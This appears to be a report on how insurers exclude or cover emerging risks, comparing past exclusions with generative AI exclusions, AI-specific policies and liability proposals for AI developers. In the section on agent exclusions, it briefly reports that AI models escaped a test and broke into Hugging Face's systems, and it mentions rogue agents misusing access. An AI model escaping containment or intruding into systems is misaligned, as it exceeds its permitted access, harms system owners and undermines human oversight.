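| Electromagnetic fields | None known | By 2015, first use unknown | Reportedly by 2015 in London (weak evidence) | Insurers' fear of another asbestos | None known |
| Nanotechnology | None known | September 2008 | Never | One insurance group, acting alone | Most policies stayed silent |
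| Asbestos, US | From the 1970s, no single date | By 1981 in some policies; no reliable date for a standard form | About 1986 for mining and chemical companies | Claims | Old occurrence policies |
| Pollution, US | No single date | 1970; absolute version in November 1985 | From 1973; absolute version from 1986 | Court rulings and losses | Separate environmental policies |
| PFAS, US | Not yet clear | December 2022 or June 2023 (disputed) | Spreading in 2024, no count | Regulation and lawsuits | No new cover, according to Big “I” |

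Most of the early exclusions that spread were easy for insurers to adopt. The year 2000 property exclusion probably spread for the same reason as the virus exclusion, because insurers thought they were giving up little and few customers were likely to object. Reinsurers pressed for an early exclusion only in the nuclear case.

Insurers' fear of a risk did not always make its exclusion common. They compared both nanotubes and electromagnetic fields to asbestos, but apparently only the exclusion for electromagnetic fields became common. The most likely reason is that nanotechnology was entering many ordinary products, so an insurer that excluded it could have lost far more business.

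Pollution also shows a weakness in using three dates. Adopting an exclusion early protects an insurer only if courts uphold the wording, which the dates don't record. The 1970 wording was written and adopted before the largest cleanup bills, which would make the withdrawal anticipatory, but insurers still paid because some courts read the exclusion narrowly.

These cases still can't show how often early exclusions turn out to be false alarms, because underwriters must have discussed many perils and set them aside without publishing anything. Even the nanotechnology documents might have been lost if a law firm had not printed them before the insurer took them down.

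### How long exclusions last

Exclusions tend to stay in use after the fears that produced them have passed. PropertyCasualty360's *CGL Endorsements* (2008) still listed ISO's year 2000 forms among liability endorsements. AXA's *Date Recognition Exclusion Clause AVN 2000A* (2003) is a version dated more than three years after the deadline. PropertyCasualty360's *Date Recognition* (2015) warned that some insurers of company directors might still be using such an exclusion.

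At Lloyd's, a SARS exclusion from March 2006 remained active until the Lloyd's Market Association's *Notice to Members* (2026) proposed archiving it in May 2026. The association's *Intention to archive (casualty) 20 January 2026* (2026) lists AIDS exclusions from 1993 and a nuclear reinsurance clause from June 1958. Insurers probably stopped using these clauses before the association moved to archive them, because its committees considered the wordings obsolete or superseded. The association's *Withdrawal of NMA2914 and NMA2915* (2025) explains that it withdrew these two old cyber clauses in April 2025, although they had stopped meeting Lloyd's rules in January 2020.

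What happened to the cover is better evidence. Leaving aside the year 2000 exclusions, which soon became redundant, the table shows no clear case of ordinary insurers choosing to drop a widely used exclusion. Congress overrode the terrorism exclusions. Cover for pollution and cyber losses returned mainly through separate policies, for which customers had to pay extra.

### The cost of each error

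When insurers exclude a peril that proves harmless, their customers lose cover they turn out not to need. The year 2000 exclusions cost most businesses little, but they had to carry an unknown risk for up to two years and would have had to pay their own lawyers if sued. Many in the industry told GAO that legal costs could exceed the claims.

Insurers made the opposite error with asbestos, which cost them about $100 billion, much of it under policies whose premiums did not allow for asbestos disease. But that money paid for the care and compensation of people who were ill. If insurers had excluded asbestos in 1950, those people would have had to rely on the manufacturers, many of which went bankrupt.

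## What insurers have done about AI since 2024

US insurers have obtained permission to exclude AI from many business policies, but nobody seems to have counted the policies that now exclude it. By December 2026 they had standard exclusions for generative AI (which produces text, images or code), and state regulators had refused very few requests to use AI exclusions. By then, some London insurers and a few startups had begun selling cover that expressly names AI.

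| Date | Event | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AXA XL adds generative AI to some cyber policies | Affirmative cover |
| 2025 | W. R. Berkley introduces an "absolute" AI exclusion | Wording |
| October 2025 | The trade press describes ISO's generative AI exclusions | Wording |
| January 1, 2026 | ISO's exclusions become available | Wording ready for use |
| April 2026 | The press reports that regulators approved over 80% of large insurers' requests | Approval |
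| June 2026 | CFC adds AI cover to seven kinds of policy | Affirmative cover |
| July 2026 | Verisk confirms that ISO is drafting exclusions for AI agents | Draft |
| September 2026 | The trade press reports that most insurers are still silent on AI | No figure for attachment |

### What ISO's exclusions remove

ISO wrote three generative AI exclusions that are optional for insurers. In a commercial general liability policy, Coverage A is for bodily injury and property damage, and Coverage B is for "personal and advertising injury", such as libel. Big “I” explains that form CG 40 47 removes cover for harm arising out of generative AI under both sections, while CG 40 48 removes it only under Coverage B. CG 35 08 is for companies that buy a separate policy for their products and completed work, and it removes cover for bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI.

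ISO defines generative AI as a machine-based system, trained on data, that can create "content or responses". For the heater company, the two general liability forms would probably work as follows:

| Loss | With CG 40 47 | With CG 40 48 |
|---|---|---|
| The company's chatbot tells a customer to dry clothes on a heater, and the house burns down | Excluded | Covered |
| An advertisement written by AI falsely accuses a rival of selling dangerous heaters | Excluded | Excluded |
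| An inspection system that only marks photographs "pass" or "fail" misses a fault, and a house burns down | Open to dispute | Covered |
| A visitor slips on a wet factory floor | Covered | Covered |

The inspection system is hard to classify because the definition includes "responses", and the insurer could argue that "fail" is one. The company could reply that the system only sorts photographs, as older kinds of AI did long before the term "generative AI" came into use.

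The exclusions may also apply when AI played only a small part in a loss. If an engineer used a coding assistant to write a few lines of a thermostat's software and the thermostat failed and started a fire, the insurer could argue that the fire arose out of generative AI. Courts have yet to settle such questions. The insurance lawyer Alana McMullin told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that there was no leading case on AI exclusions, and in December Lyons still described the fights over cover as "coming".

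### Berkley's absolute exclusion

W. R. Berkley, a US commercial insurer, wrote a much broader exclusion for three other types of policy, which protect company directors and officers, professionals whose mistakes cost clients money, and people who manage employee benefit plans. Insurance Journal dates the exclusion to 2025. CSIS notes that the *Financial Times* reported on Berkley's regulatory filing in November 2025, but the exact filing date is unclear.

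*AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026) reproduces an "absolute" exclusion that matches the published extracts from Berkley's. It removes cover for claims based on any "actual or alleged" use of AI by anyone, so an allegation that AI was involved is enough to trigger it. It also applies to the policyholder's failure to detect content that someone else made with AI. For example, if a criminal used AI to imitate a client's voice and persuaded an accountant to transfer the client's money, the accountant's insurer could refuse to pay when the client sued, even if the accountant had never used AI.

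The exclusion would also apply if the heater company's shareholders sued its directors for exaggerating how much money its AI saved. It would not affect a claim for a burned house, because that falls under general liability.

Hopkins also gives a sample definition of AI that includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions or decisions. An insurer using that definition could easily show that the heater company's inspection system was AI.

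### Filings and approvals

More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS. The groups seeking them include Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, Tokio Marine and AIG. AIG told regulators that generative AI was a "wide-ranging technology" and that claims would probably increase, but said it had no current plans to use its exclusion.

Seven insurers accounted for more than 60% of the generative AI exclusions in early 2026 filings, and Liberty Mutual and AXA alone for almost 28%, according to the analysis by the tracking company Insuraviews that Big “I” cites. Many of the forms closely followed ISO's language, but some insurers wrote their own definitions, which named language models, image generators and autonomous agents.

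Published approval rates differ widely. On April 23, the technology news site The Information reported that regulators had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* adds that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most. Insuraviews put the approval rate at just over 41%, but found that regulators had rejected less than 1% of the filings. Most of the others were presumably still under review, in which case regulators had approved at least 97% of the filings they had decided.

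Regulators that did refuse an exclusion usually thought it was too broad or did not define generative AI properly. They also objected to wording that released the insurer from defending its customer in court, and to conflicts with new state AI laws. Insuraviews' presenters said regulators normally reject new exclusions far more often than they rejected these. Regulators may have been more lenient because an approved form does not oblige any insurer to use it.

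### How many policies exclude AI

Nobody appears to have published a reliable figure for the adoption of generative AI exclusions since Verisk's Joe Lam said in July that he had none. The closest is in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026), which reported 2,369 exclusion "records" in force in August. These may be forms that insurers have filed, in which case the count doesn't measure how many policies contain the exclusions. If they are policies, they are a tiny share of the millions that US businesses hold.

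George Lewin-Smith, a co-founder of the AI insurance startup Testudo, predicted that 95% of insurers would use ISO's exclusions immediately. Testudo sells insurance against the losses those exclusions leave uncovered, so it stood to gain if he was right. He seems to have been wrong, because *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that most insurers were still silent on AI and that the market had no clear standard.

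Another startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), published an estimate in July with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to CSIS, they estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover that nobody had priced. AIUC also sells AI insurance, so it benefits if customers and insurers worry about silent cover, but its estimate is consistent with the other evidence.

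Insurers could still add the exclusions to many more policies quickly. PYMNTS cites a law firm's figure that about 82% of US property and casualty policies are based on ISO forms, so most insurers could add the exclusions without redesigning their policies. Based on past experience, McMullin expects "rapid adoption" of some version of an AI exclusion in most lines of insurance. Virus exclusions did spread widely before any large American loss, but broad cyber exclusions spread much more slowly.

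Insurers can also reduce cover for AI without excluding it, by adding a sublimit, which is a lower maximum for one type of loss. A count of AI exclusions would miss policies that only have a sublimit. Suppose the heater company's cyber policy pays up to $5 million, but only $250,000 for a loss involving AI. If an attacker corrupts the inspection system and the company loses $3 million, the insurer pays $250,000. PYMNTS cites a *Financial Times* report that insurers are moving to cap AI losses in cyber policies, and CSIS describes similar caps in professional liability.

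A company that loses cover may recover little from its AI supplier. OpenAI's standard business terms, as CSIS quotes them, generally limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. If the heater company paid $40,000 for its chatbot and the chatbot's advice led to $2 million of fire damage, the company could recover at most $40,000 under such terms. OpenAI and some other suppliers make an exception for intellectual property claims against their customers.

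### Exclusions for AI agents

AI agents can act on their own, for example by changing files, sending emails or buying goods. On July 10, 2026, Verisk confirmed that ISO was drafting insurance exclusions for AI agents, according to CSIS. Six days later, the AI company Hugging Face disclosed a break-in to its systems, and OpenAI then admitted that its models had broken in after escaping a test. The break-in did not cause a major loss, and the publicity cannot have prompted ISO's work, which was already under way.

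ISO's existing exclusions probably apply to many agents, because most run on language models that create text and code. But if an agent shut off a building's heating and the pipes burst, the customer could argue that an action, rather than any content or response, had caused the damage. A separate exclusion for agents would help insurers avoid that dispute.

AI agents may also fall outside cyber policies by accident. According to CSIS, security chiefs have been advised to check how their cyber and technology liability policies define a "user". If the definition covers only employees and contractors, the policy might not cover what a rogue agent does with the access the company gave it.

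### AI under London's cyber clauses

London insurers had already dealt with part of the risk, because AI is software and Lloyd's had required them to address cyber losses since 2020. *Potential for AI (cyber) exposure in LMA model cyber clauses*, a January 2026 table from the Lloyd's Market Association (LMA), sorts the association's existing clauses by how much AI exposure they leave with the insurer. It rates full exclusions as low, exclusions with write-backs and clauses that grant limited cover as medium, and clauses that grant fuller cover as high.

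Of the association's two property clauses from 2019, LMA5401 is in the low group and LMA5400 is in the medium group, because only LMA5400 restores cover for accidental fires and explosions. An insurer using LMA5400 would therefore pay if an error by the AI controlling the heater company's ovens started a fire, although the clause does not mention AI.

Cyber clauses fit AI less well when the software works as its makers intended. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice may not have malfunctioned, and an insurer might struggle to show that the advice was a cyber incident.

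Underwriters also know little about what their customers do with AI. In mid-2025 the association surveyed 144 people in the London market, and it acknowledged that most of the answers reflected opinion rather than data. According to CSIS, insurers collected little information about AI when they sold policies and often could not tell whether a customer used it. 86% of underwriters expected customers to use more AI over the next two to three years. The boards of firms that manage Lloyd's insurers ranked AI second among their risks, after geopolitics.

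The London market seems to have no equivalent of ISO's exclusions, and there is no sign that Lloyd's has set a deadline for AI like the one it set for cyber. The absolute exclusion that Hopkins showed to the association's wordings forum in April was an example in a law firm's slides. Hopkins also suggested questions for underwriters to ask, such as who checks the AI's output and what qualifications they have.

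Some British insurers are replacing silent cover with wording that expressly covers AI, while American insurers are concentrating on excluding it, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. In September 2026, for example, the London insurer Beazley introduced what it called a "clarifying endorsement" on AI-related attacks for its cyber policies, reported in Insurance Age's *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement* (2026).

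### Policies that cover AI expressly

Policies that name AI differ greatly in what has to happen before they pay. CSIS, Big “I” and Jia and colleagues describe the main ones:

| Seller | What triggers payment |
|---|---|
| Munich Re, through aiSure | The AI's measured performance falls below an agreed level |
| Armilla | AI errors or poor performance lead to legal costs, damages or a regulatory breach |
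| Testudo | Someone makes a claim during the policy year over the customer's use of generative AI |
| AXA XL, as part of a cyber policy | Someone corrupts the data behind the customer's own AI, or the customer breaches usage rights or the EU's AI Act |
| PICC, in China | Someone claims that AI content infringed copyright or harmed a person's image rights or reputation |

Munich Re has sold aiSure since 2018. If it agrees with the heater company that the inspection system should catch at least 98% of faulty heaters, and the rate falls to 95%, the policy can pay for the company's financial loss even if no house has burned down and nobody has sued. Munich Re can set a price because its experts first examine the system and estimate its error rate. Testudo's policy would pay only after someone made a claim, but it would cover the kinds of injury and damage that CG 40 47 excludes.

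Several sellers avoid the customers they find hardest to assess. Testudo does not insure companies that develop AI or adapt it for sale. AXA XL, by contrast, covers companies that develop or run their own generative models, but generally not those that use a service such as ChatGPT. Its parent, AXA, filed many of the exclusions in Insuraviews' data, so the group can exclude AI risks from ordinary policies and charge separately for those it chooses to cover.

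CFC, the underwriting firm that in 2015 described its electromagnetic field exclusion as standard, has added AI cover to existing policies instead of selling it separately. It did so across seven product lines in June 2026, according to CSIS. This is probably easier for customers, because they don't have to work out which of two policies should pay.

Armilla offers limits of up to $25 million per customer, and AIUC up to $50 million. PYMNTS reports that separate AI liability policies have limits of $2 million to $50 million, with yearly premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. These limits would cover most lawsuits against a heater company but are far too small for a disaster. Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers,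 2026).

The market is also small. Jia and colleagues cite a Deloitte forecast of $4.7 billion for AI insurance worldwide by 2032, about a third of what customers paid for cyber insurance in 2025. Rosanes noted in August that no admitted insurer offered a product to replace the cover that generative AI exclusions remove. American businesses that want that cover back must therefore look to surplus lines insurers.

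China's government is pushing insurers to offer more cover. In March 2026, four agencies issued guidelines that named AI as a priority for specialized insurance and called for reserves to support it. State-controlled PICC had already begun testing its policy for AI content.

### The Geneva Association's assessment

The Geneva Association commissioned a survey of 600 people who help choose insurance for businesses in China, France, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States. More than 90% saw a need for generative AI cover, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. Jia and colleagues call this willingness "surprisingly high" and advise caution, since respondents did not actually have to pay.

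Businesses that used generative AI more often, or had already suffered a serious failure, were more interested in cover. Insurers that charged everyone the same price could therefore attract the worst risks. Demand was weaker among the smallest firms, fewer than 40% of which would pay at least 10% more.

Over 60% of medium-sized and large businesses surveyed in early 2025 believed that their policies covered generative AI risks. They may have been right at the time, because most policies neither explicitly covered nor excluded those risks. But a business that assumes it has cover is less likely to notice an exclusion at renewal.

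The association's report also contains a table of 14 AI perils against eight types of business insurance. CSIS counts 112 combinations, with cover available for 13, limited for nine and excluded for 90. The table is poor evidence of the retreat by insurers that CSIS sees in it, because Jia and colleagues adapted it from a document the broker Aon produced in 2023, long before insurers could use ISO's exclusions. Many of the gaps also have little to do with AI. An employment policy, for example, does not normally pay for a product recall, whatever made the product faulty. General liability and product liability policies still covered bodily injury and property damage from AI, but CG 40 47 now lets insurers exclude those losses.

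The report then scores generative AI on Berliner's nine criteria. A Geneva Association summary (2026) lists the three most serious problems as the largest possible loss, the average loss, and customers knowing more about the risk than insurers do. CSIS names the same three in its main discussion but elsewhere replaces the average loss with loss frequency. The report's assessment of frequency is more optimistic because it predicts enough claims to provide useful data in the medium term.

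The average loss is a problem because similar failures can have very different costs. CSIS lists cases ranging from the C$812 Air Canada had to pay over its chatbot's bad advice to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. However, those two cases involve quite different legal risks, which insurers could separate by charging AI users and AI developers different prices.

Jia and colleagues describe their scoring as subjective and a basis for discussion. They think older kinds of AI fit Berliner's criteria fairly well, because those systems do narrower tasks and insurers can more easily predict their failures. That supports ISO's decision to exclude only generative AI, provided courts can distinguish it from the older kinds.

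### Marsh's objection

In October 2026, the insurance broker Marsh publicly opposed broad AI exclusions. Its chief executive, John Doyle, told analysts they could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). He also said there had been very few claims so far.

Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's risk business, argued that AI is often a new form of an old risk, and that nobody will be able to separate it from the other causes of a loss. A heater fire might involve a loose wire, a rushed repair and an AI inspection that missed both. If the policy included CG 40 47, the insurer and the policyholder could spend years arguing over whether the fire arose out of generative AI. Studer accepted that AI also exposes gaps in existing policies but was not sure that it creates any wholly new type of risk.

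Marsh earns money by arranging insurance, so it has an interest in keeping policies broad and easy to sell. But its opposition matters, because insurers rely on brokers for customers. Pressure from brokers had already helped slow British insurers' work on silent cyber cover.

### Whether any wording targets a catastrophe

No published AI exclusion appears to depend on the size of the loss or the number of businesses it affects. CG 40 47 excludes a $10,000 claim for a scorched carpet as well as a $10 billion disaster, and Berkley's exclusion has no threshold either. By contrast, ISO's revised terrorism exclusion generally applied only to large attacks, and part of Lloyd's 2022 cyber requirement applied only to state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country.

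Insurers worry about an AI catastrophe. Aon's Kevin Kalinich told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that insurers could not afford a mistake by one AI provider that led to 1,000 or 10,000 losses. An exclusion limited to such events would leave everyday claims covered, so few customers would be likely to object. To apply it, however, insurers would need to show that thousands of claims had the same cause. This would rarely be difficult after a bombing, but a fault in a widely used AI model might take months to trace.

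The wordings also reflect the claims insurers have seen, which are mostly ordinary lawsuits. By Testudo's count, cumulative US lawsuits involving generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. A Gallagher study cited by Insurance Journal found that patent, copyright and personal rights claims made up about a third of AI cases. CG 40 48 and Berkley's exclusion apply to disputes like these, and neither removes cover for physical injury or damage under a general liability policy.

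Insuraviews found that about 40% of the generative AI exclusions insurers had filed were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay only after a customer's main policy has reached its limit. This is the closest insurers have come to focusing on large losses. These exclusions protect insurers from a single enormous claim, but they do little about many moderate claims with the same cause. If a faulty AI model left 10,000 businesses with claims of $500,000 each, and every business had a main policy with a $1 million limit, the main insurers would owe $5 billion. The umbrella insurers would owe nothing, even without an exclusion.

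## Which pattern catastrophic AI risk is following

By December 2026, no AI failure had cost insurers enough to set a loss date, and there was no evidence that most policies excluded AI. Some observers think insurers are already withdrawing before a major loss, as they did with nuclear hazard. Others expect them to wait for a disaster, as they did with terrorism. Many in the industry think insurers will treat AI as they treated cyber risk, first excluding it from ordinary policies and then selling separate cover.

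All three groups have evidence for their views, partly because they look at different customers. Insurers have offered only limited cover to the few companies that develop the most advanced models. Far more businesses use those models, and most of their policies neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI losses. A catastrophe could lead to claims mainly under these users' policies.

### Everyday claims and catastrophic losses

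If the heater company's chatbot invents a safety instruction and a house burns down, an insurer can pay the claim out of a year's premiums. But a fault in the underlying model could make 10,000 companies' chatbots give dangerous advice in the same week, and the resulting claims could threaten insurers' capital.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored both kinds of loss on six criteria condensed from Berliner's. Hallucinations are false statements that an AI presents as fact.

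| Criterion | Hallucination | Failure of a widely shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Losses are random | Met | Met |
| Insurers can estimate likelihood and size | Met | Partly met |
| Losses are independent | Met | Not met |
| The largest loss has a limit | Met | Not met |
| Both sides can accept the premium | Met | Not met |
| Customers do not cause losses on purpose | Met | Met |

The two columns can overlap. A fault in a model that many customers use could produce thousands of hallucinations, and each customer's insurer would see only an ordinary claim.

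Leung and colleagues also compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using mainly public documents. They classified 461 of the combinations: 243 as covered, 91 as excluded, and 127 as silent or unclear. They counted a threat as covered if the marketing material named it, so they treat 243 as an upper limit.

Eight products claimed to cover hallucinations. If one model's failure caused losses for many insurers, a policy might still pay a single customer's share, but no publicly offered product protected insurers against the combined losses.

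### Whether lawsuits already drive the exclusions

Litigation helps explain why insurers wanted exclusions for everyday claims. Wolfe Research, cited by CSIS, estimated that US businesses faced about 800 AI-related consumer lawsuits in 2025, 140% more than in 2024. AIG told regulators it expected more claims. ISO's narrower form, CG 40 48, leaves physical harm covered, so it looks like a response to lawsuits rather than to fear of catastrophe.

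But a lawsuit is not an insured loss, and Marsh's chief executive said in October 2026 that there had been very few claims. The largest known payment is the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay authors in a copyright case. The settlement probably came too late to prompt ISO's exclusions, because the trade press was describing the finished forms soon afterwards, in early October 2025. It also concerned a developer's use of books, a risk the heater company does not have.

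Insurers therefore introduced the exclusions for everyday claims partly in response to lawsuits, though not to an insured loss large enough to move the market. Their fear of a catastrophe is not based on any comparable experience.

### The case for anticipatory withdrawal

ISO published its AI exclusion wording before any catastrophic AI loss, dozens of insurers filed exclusions, and regulators refused very few. CSIS thinks AI exclusions could become normal in the next round of renewals. The year 2000 and virus exclusions show that US insurers can remove a peril from many policies without first suffering a large loss.

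The industry has also identified the kind of danger that worried nuclear insurers. Aon's Kevin Kalinich, for example, has warned that one AI provider's mistake could cause thousands of losses.

Developers' restrictions on their most capable models may give insurers another reason to refuse the risk early. CSIS cites a June 2026 analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that these restrictions left insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". According to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market*, Gallagher Re also considers the usual tests of AI models poorly suited to underwriting because most measure accuracy on controlled datasets. The reinsurance underwriters whom Kunreuther and colleagues interviewed tended to decline a risk if they suspected an important fact was missing, and insurers who cannot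 examine a model are in a similar position.

However, Kalinich works for a broker, and insurers such as AIG have given regulators less dramatic reasons.

The comparison with virus exclusions is also weaker than it seems. Insurers lost little business by adding those exclusions because few customers thought they had pandemic cover. But more than 60% of the medium-sized and large businesses in the Geneva Association's survey believed that their policies covered generative AI, so an insurer that excludes AI is taking away cover that many customers think they have bought. In that respect AI is more like nanotechnology, which most insurers never excluded.

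### The case for waiting until a loss

Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* (2026) gives the best account of why insurers might hold back from excluding AI. Its sources said in June that they did not often see US insurers or reinsurers using AI exclusions. Liability insurance prices were falling, which made insurers reluctant to offer less cover than their competitors. In London, David Powell, the LMA's head of technical underwriting, said the association was still "waiting for an instruction from a market" to write something.

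The hypothetical insurer would lose $6 million a year in profit if it were the only one to exclude a peril, so the exclusion would make sense only if the yearly chance of disaster were at least 2%. If a soft market raised the lost profit to $9 million, the chance would have to be at least 3%. Falling prices can therefore keep cover silent even as insurers become more worried.

Many insurers may not have estimated that chance at all. Lockton Re, another reinsurance broker, wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not "model, underwrite, or price AI risks", according to CSIS. AIUC estimates that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent, which would fit this.

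Trout, who works for AIUC, argues that a catastrophe could therefore cause a sudden correction like the one after September 11. The disruption could be wider this time, because insurers would be excluding a technology that businesses in every industry already use.

Insurance Insider's sources doubted there would be a single shock and expected silent AI losses to build up gradually across several types of liability insurance, where claims take years to emerge. Insurers already expect to pay more than they had planned on liability policies from 2022 to 2025, because of larger legal awards and investors who finance lawsuits. AI claims under the same policies could go unnoticed for some time. In that case, the history of AI cover would look more like that of asbestos, with insurers withdrawing after years of rising claims and no clear loss date.

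Swift (2026), in *Large losses likely before AI becomes stand-alone insurance class*, reports a forecast that a few large, connected losses will probably fall on existing insurance products before AI becomes a separate class. This forecast falls between the anticipatory and loss-driven patterns.

This case is weaker because it depends on an event that has not happened. Policies would look the same today whether insurers were going to exclude AI after a disaster or never exclude it.

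### The case for a repeat of cyber

Gretchen Hoff Varner, a lawyer who has advised insurers on AI exclusions, told CSIS's readers to expect the "same playbook" that insurers used for cyber, in which they excluded the losses and created a new product. Semafor and EconoFact also compare AI with cyber, because insurers had little data when they began to cover cyber losses too. Separate AI policies are already on sale. Bill Pieroni of the technology company DXC told Insurance Insider that they could bring in $1 billion of premiums by 2029, about 7% of what customers paid for cyber insurance in 2025.

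The order of events does not match Hoff Varner's description very well. Munich Re began selling AI cover in 2018, and AXA XL added it to cyber policies in October 2024, both before ISO's AI exclusions. Cyber insurance developed in a similar order, with specialists selling narrow policies in the late 1990s, before ISO excluded data from its standard liability form. In both cases, exclusions and separate cover developed side by side.

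Pieroni also expects insurers to find AI harder than cyber to separate from other risks, because with cyber "you could wall that off". A ransomware attack is a distinct event with a date. An AI system's output becomes part of what a company does, such as giving advice or hiring people. Air Canada had to honor a discount that its chatbot had wrongly offered, just as if an employee had offered it. A business that moved its AI risk to a separate policy would have to split its ordinary liability between two policies.

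CSIS objects for a different reason, arguing that a cyber breach usually stays within one organization, whereas a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands. This understates cyber risk, since the NotPetya attack affected around 2,000 companies. CSIS itself uses the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty software update disabled computers around the world, to illustrate how an AI failure might spread.

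A stronger objection is that the separate cyber market has never covered the worst cases. Lloyd's requires cyber policies to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks, and Leung and colleagues found no product for the combined losses from a failed AI model. Insurers could take everyday AI claims through the same steps as cyber and still leave a catastrophe either uninsured or neither expressly covered nor excluded by ordinary policies.

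The cyber precedent also suggests that policies could go many years without explicitly covering or excluding AI risk. NotPetya caused large losses under policies that neither covered nor excluded cyber risk explicitly, sixteen years after London insurers began using their first cyber clauses for property insurance. Nobody has ordered insurers to clarify their cover for AI, as Lloyd's did for cyber.

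### Cover for the companies that develop AI

In October 2025, the *Financial Times* reported in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks. Another person familiar with the policy said the amount was much lower. All the sources agreed that the cover fell far short of the multibillion-dollar claims OpenAI might face. OpenAI may have bought more cover since then.

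Anthropic's settlement was five times the higher figure. CSIS says the company is paying it from its balance sheet, while Semafor says only that Anthropic will use its own funds for some of the money. Sellers reports that insurance did not cover all of it. Insurers may therefore have paid part of the settlement, but how much does not seem to be public.

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an application to sell shares to the public. The company warned in it that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident (reported in EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). It also said that its existing policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not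 cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026).

Companies have a legal reason to list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, because shareholders may sue over a risk they left out. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes that Anthropic's prospectus mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" alongside the usual warnings. This is weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely, but better evidence about the insurance market, because Anthropic has been trying to buy cover there. The head of cyber at the insurer Liberty called the warning "a signal", according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is “a signal”*.

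OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurance company that a business owns and uses to insure itself. A captive can spread the cost of a lawsuit over several years, but unless it buys reinsurance, all the money comes from its owner. It would add little to what victims could collect after a catastrophe.

### Whether low capacity is already a withdrawal

Insurers have declined to offer AI developers liability cover on a large scale. Strictly speaking, this is not a withdrawal, because there is no sign that they ever offered developers cover worth billions of dollars.

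Nuclear insurers were in a similar position in 1955, but two years later their pools could offer $60 million of liability cover for each plant. That is roughly $700 million in 2025 prices, more than twice the highest figure reported for OpenAI's cover. Low capacity for a new risk can therefore be an early stage in the development of a market.

Still, victims are left in much the same position as if insurers had withdrawn, and insurers have limited their exposure before any catastrophe. Early caution also makes the most commercial sense for catastrophic AI risk. Only a few developers lead the field, each with an obvious and very large exposure, so an insurer can refuse one without losing thousands of other customers.

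These low limits protect insurers less than they appear to. Suppose a fault in a widely used model leaves 10,000 businesses each owing $500,000 to injured customers. If the businesses' policies are silent on AI, their insurers pay $5 billion. If the developer's contracts limit its liability to a year's fees, and each business paid $40,000 that year, the insurers can recover at most $400 million from the developer. They bear the other $4.6 billion, however little cover the developer could buy.

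Injured people might sue the developer directly, because they never agreed to its contract. But if the developer's insurance cover was limited to $300 million and its own money ran out, they would go back to claiming against the businesses and their insurers.

### Trout's case for nuclear-style liability

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes treating leading AI developers much as the law treats nuclear operators. The rules would apply to a "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that caused a catastrophic loss or easily could have. Legislators might define one by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure or the kind of infrastructure affected.

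Only the developer would be liable after such an event, even if it had not been negligent. Its liability would be capped well above what it could pay from its own funds. Trout argues that a cap far above about $200 billion would probably not make developers take more care, and would only lead them to reduce their activity.

Developers would also have to buy insurance, so each would pay something for the risk in advance. Without that requirement, a developer that could not pay for a disaster would have too little reason to prevent one, and the company least worried about the danger might move fastest.

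Trout expects insurers to form a pool, because none could provide enough cover alone. Members of a pool don't compete for customers, so they could share the cost of inspections and safety research without a rival undercutting them. In a later article, Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer that the developers would own jointly. Trout would also bar developers from relying solely on captives, which are insurers owned by the company they cover.

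Trout's main evidence that insurers could price catastrophic AI risk comes from nuclear power. By the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. That proved roughly right, whereas a government report had estimated once in 20,000. Insurers can also run cheap tests on an AI model, which they could never do for a reactor meltdown.

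The proposal would change which pattern AI follows. If only developers were liable for a catastrophe, ordinary insurers could exclude catastrophes from the heater company's policy without leaving the company exposed, much as nuclear insurers did for the makers of reactor parts.

### The objection that AI is everywhere

In reply to a similar proposal from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, CSIS argues that the Price-Anderson Act applies to roughly a hundred commercial reactors in known places, all supervised by one agency, and that an accident at one of them is a single local event. AI, by contrast, is built into millions of business processes, and one faulty model could cause losses at thousands of companies with no common regulator.

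This is a good argument against insuring AI users on the nuclear model. It is weaker against Trout's proposal to insure the developers. There are even fewer of them than there are reactors, and CSIS accepts that much of the risk is concentrated with the developers.

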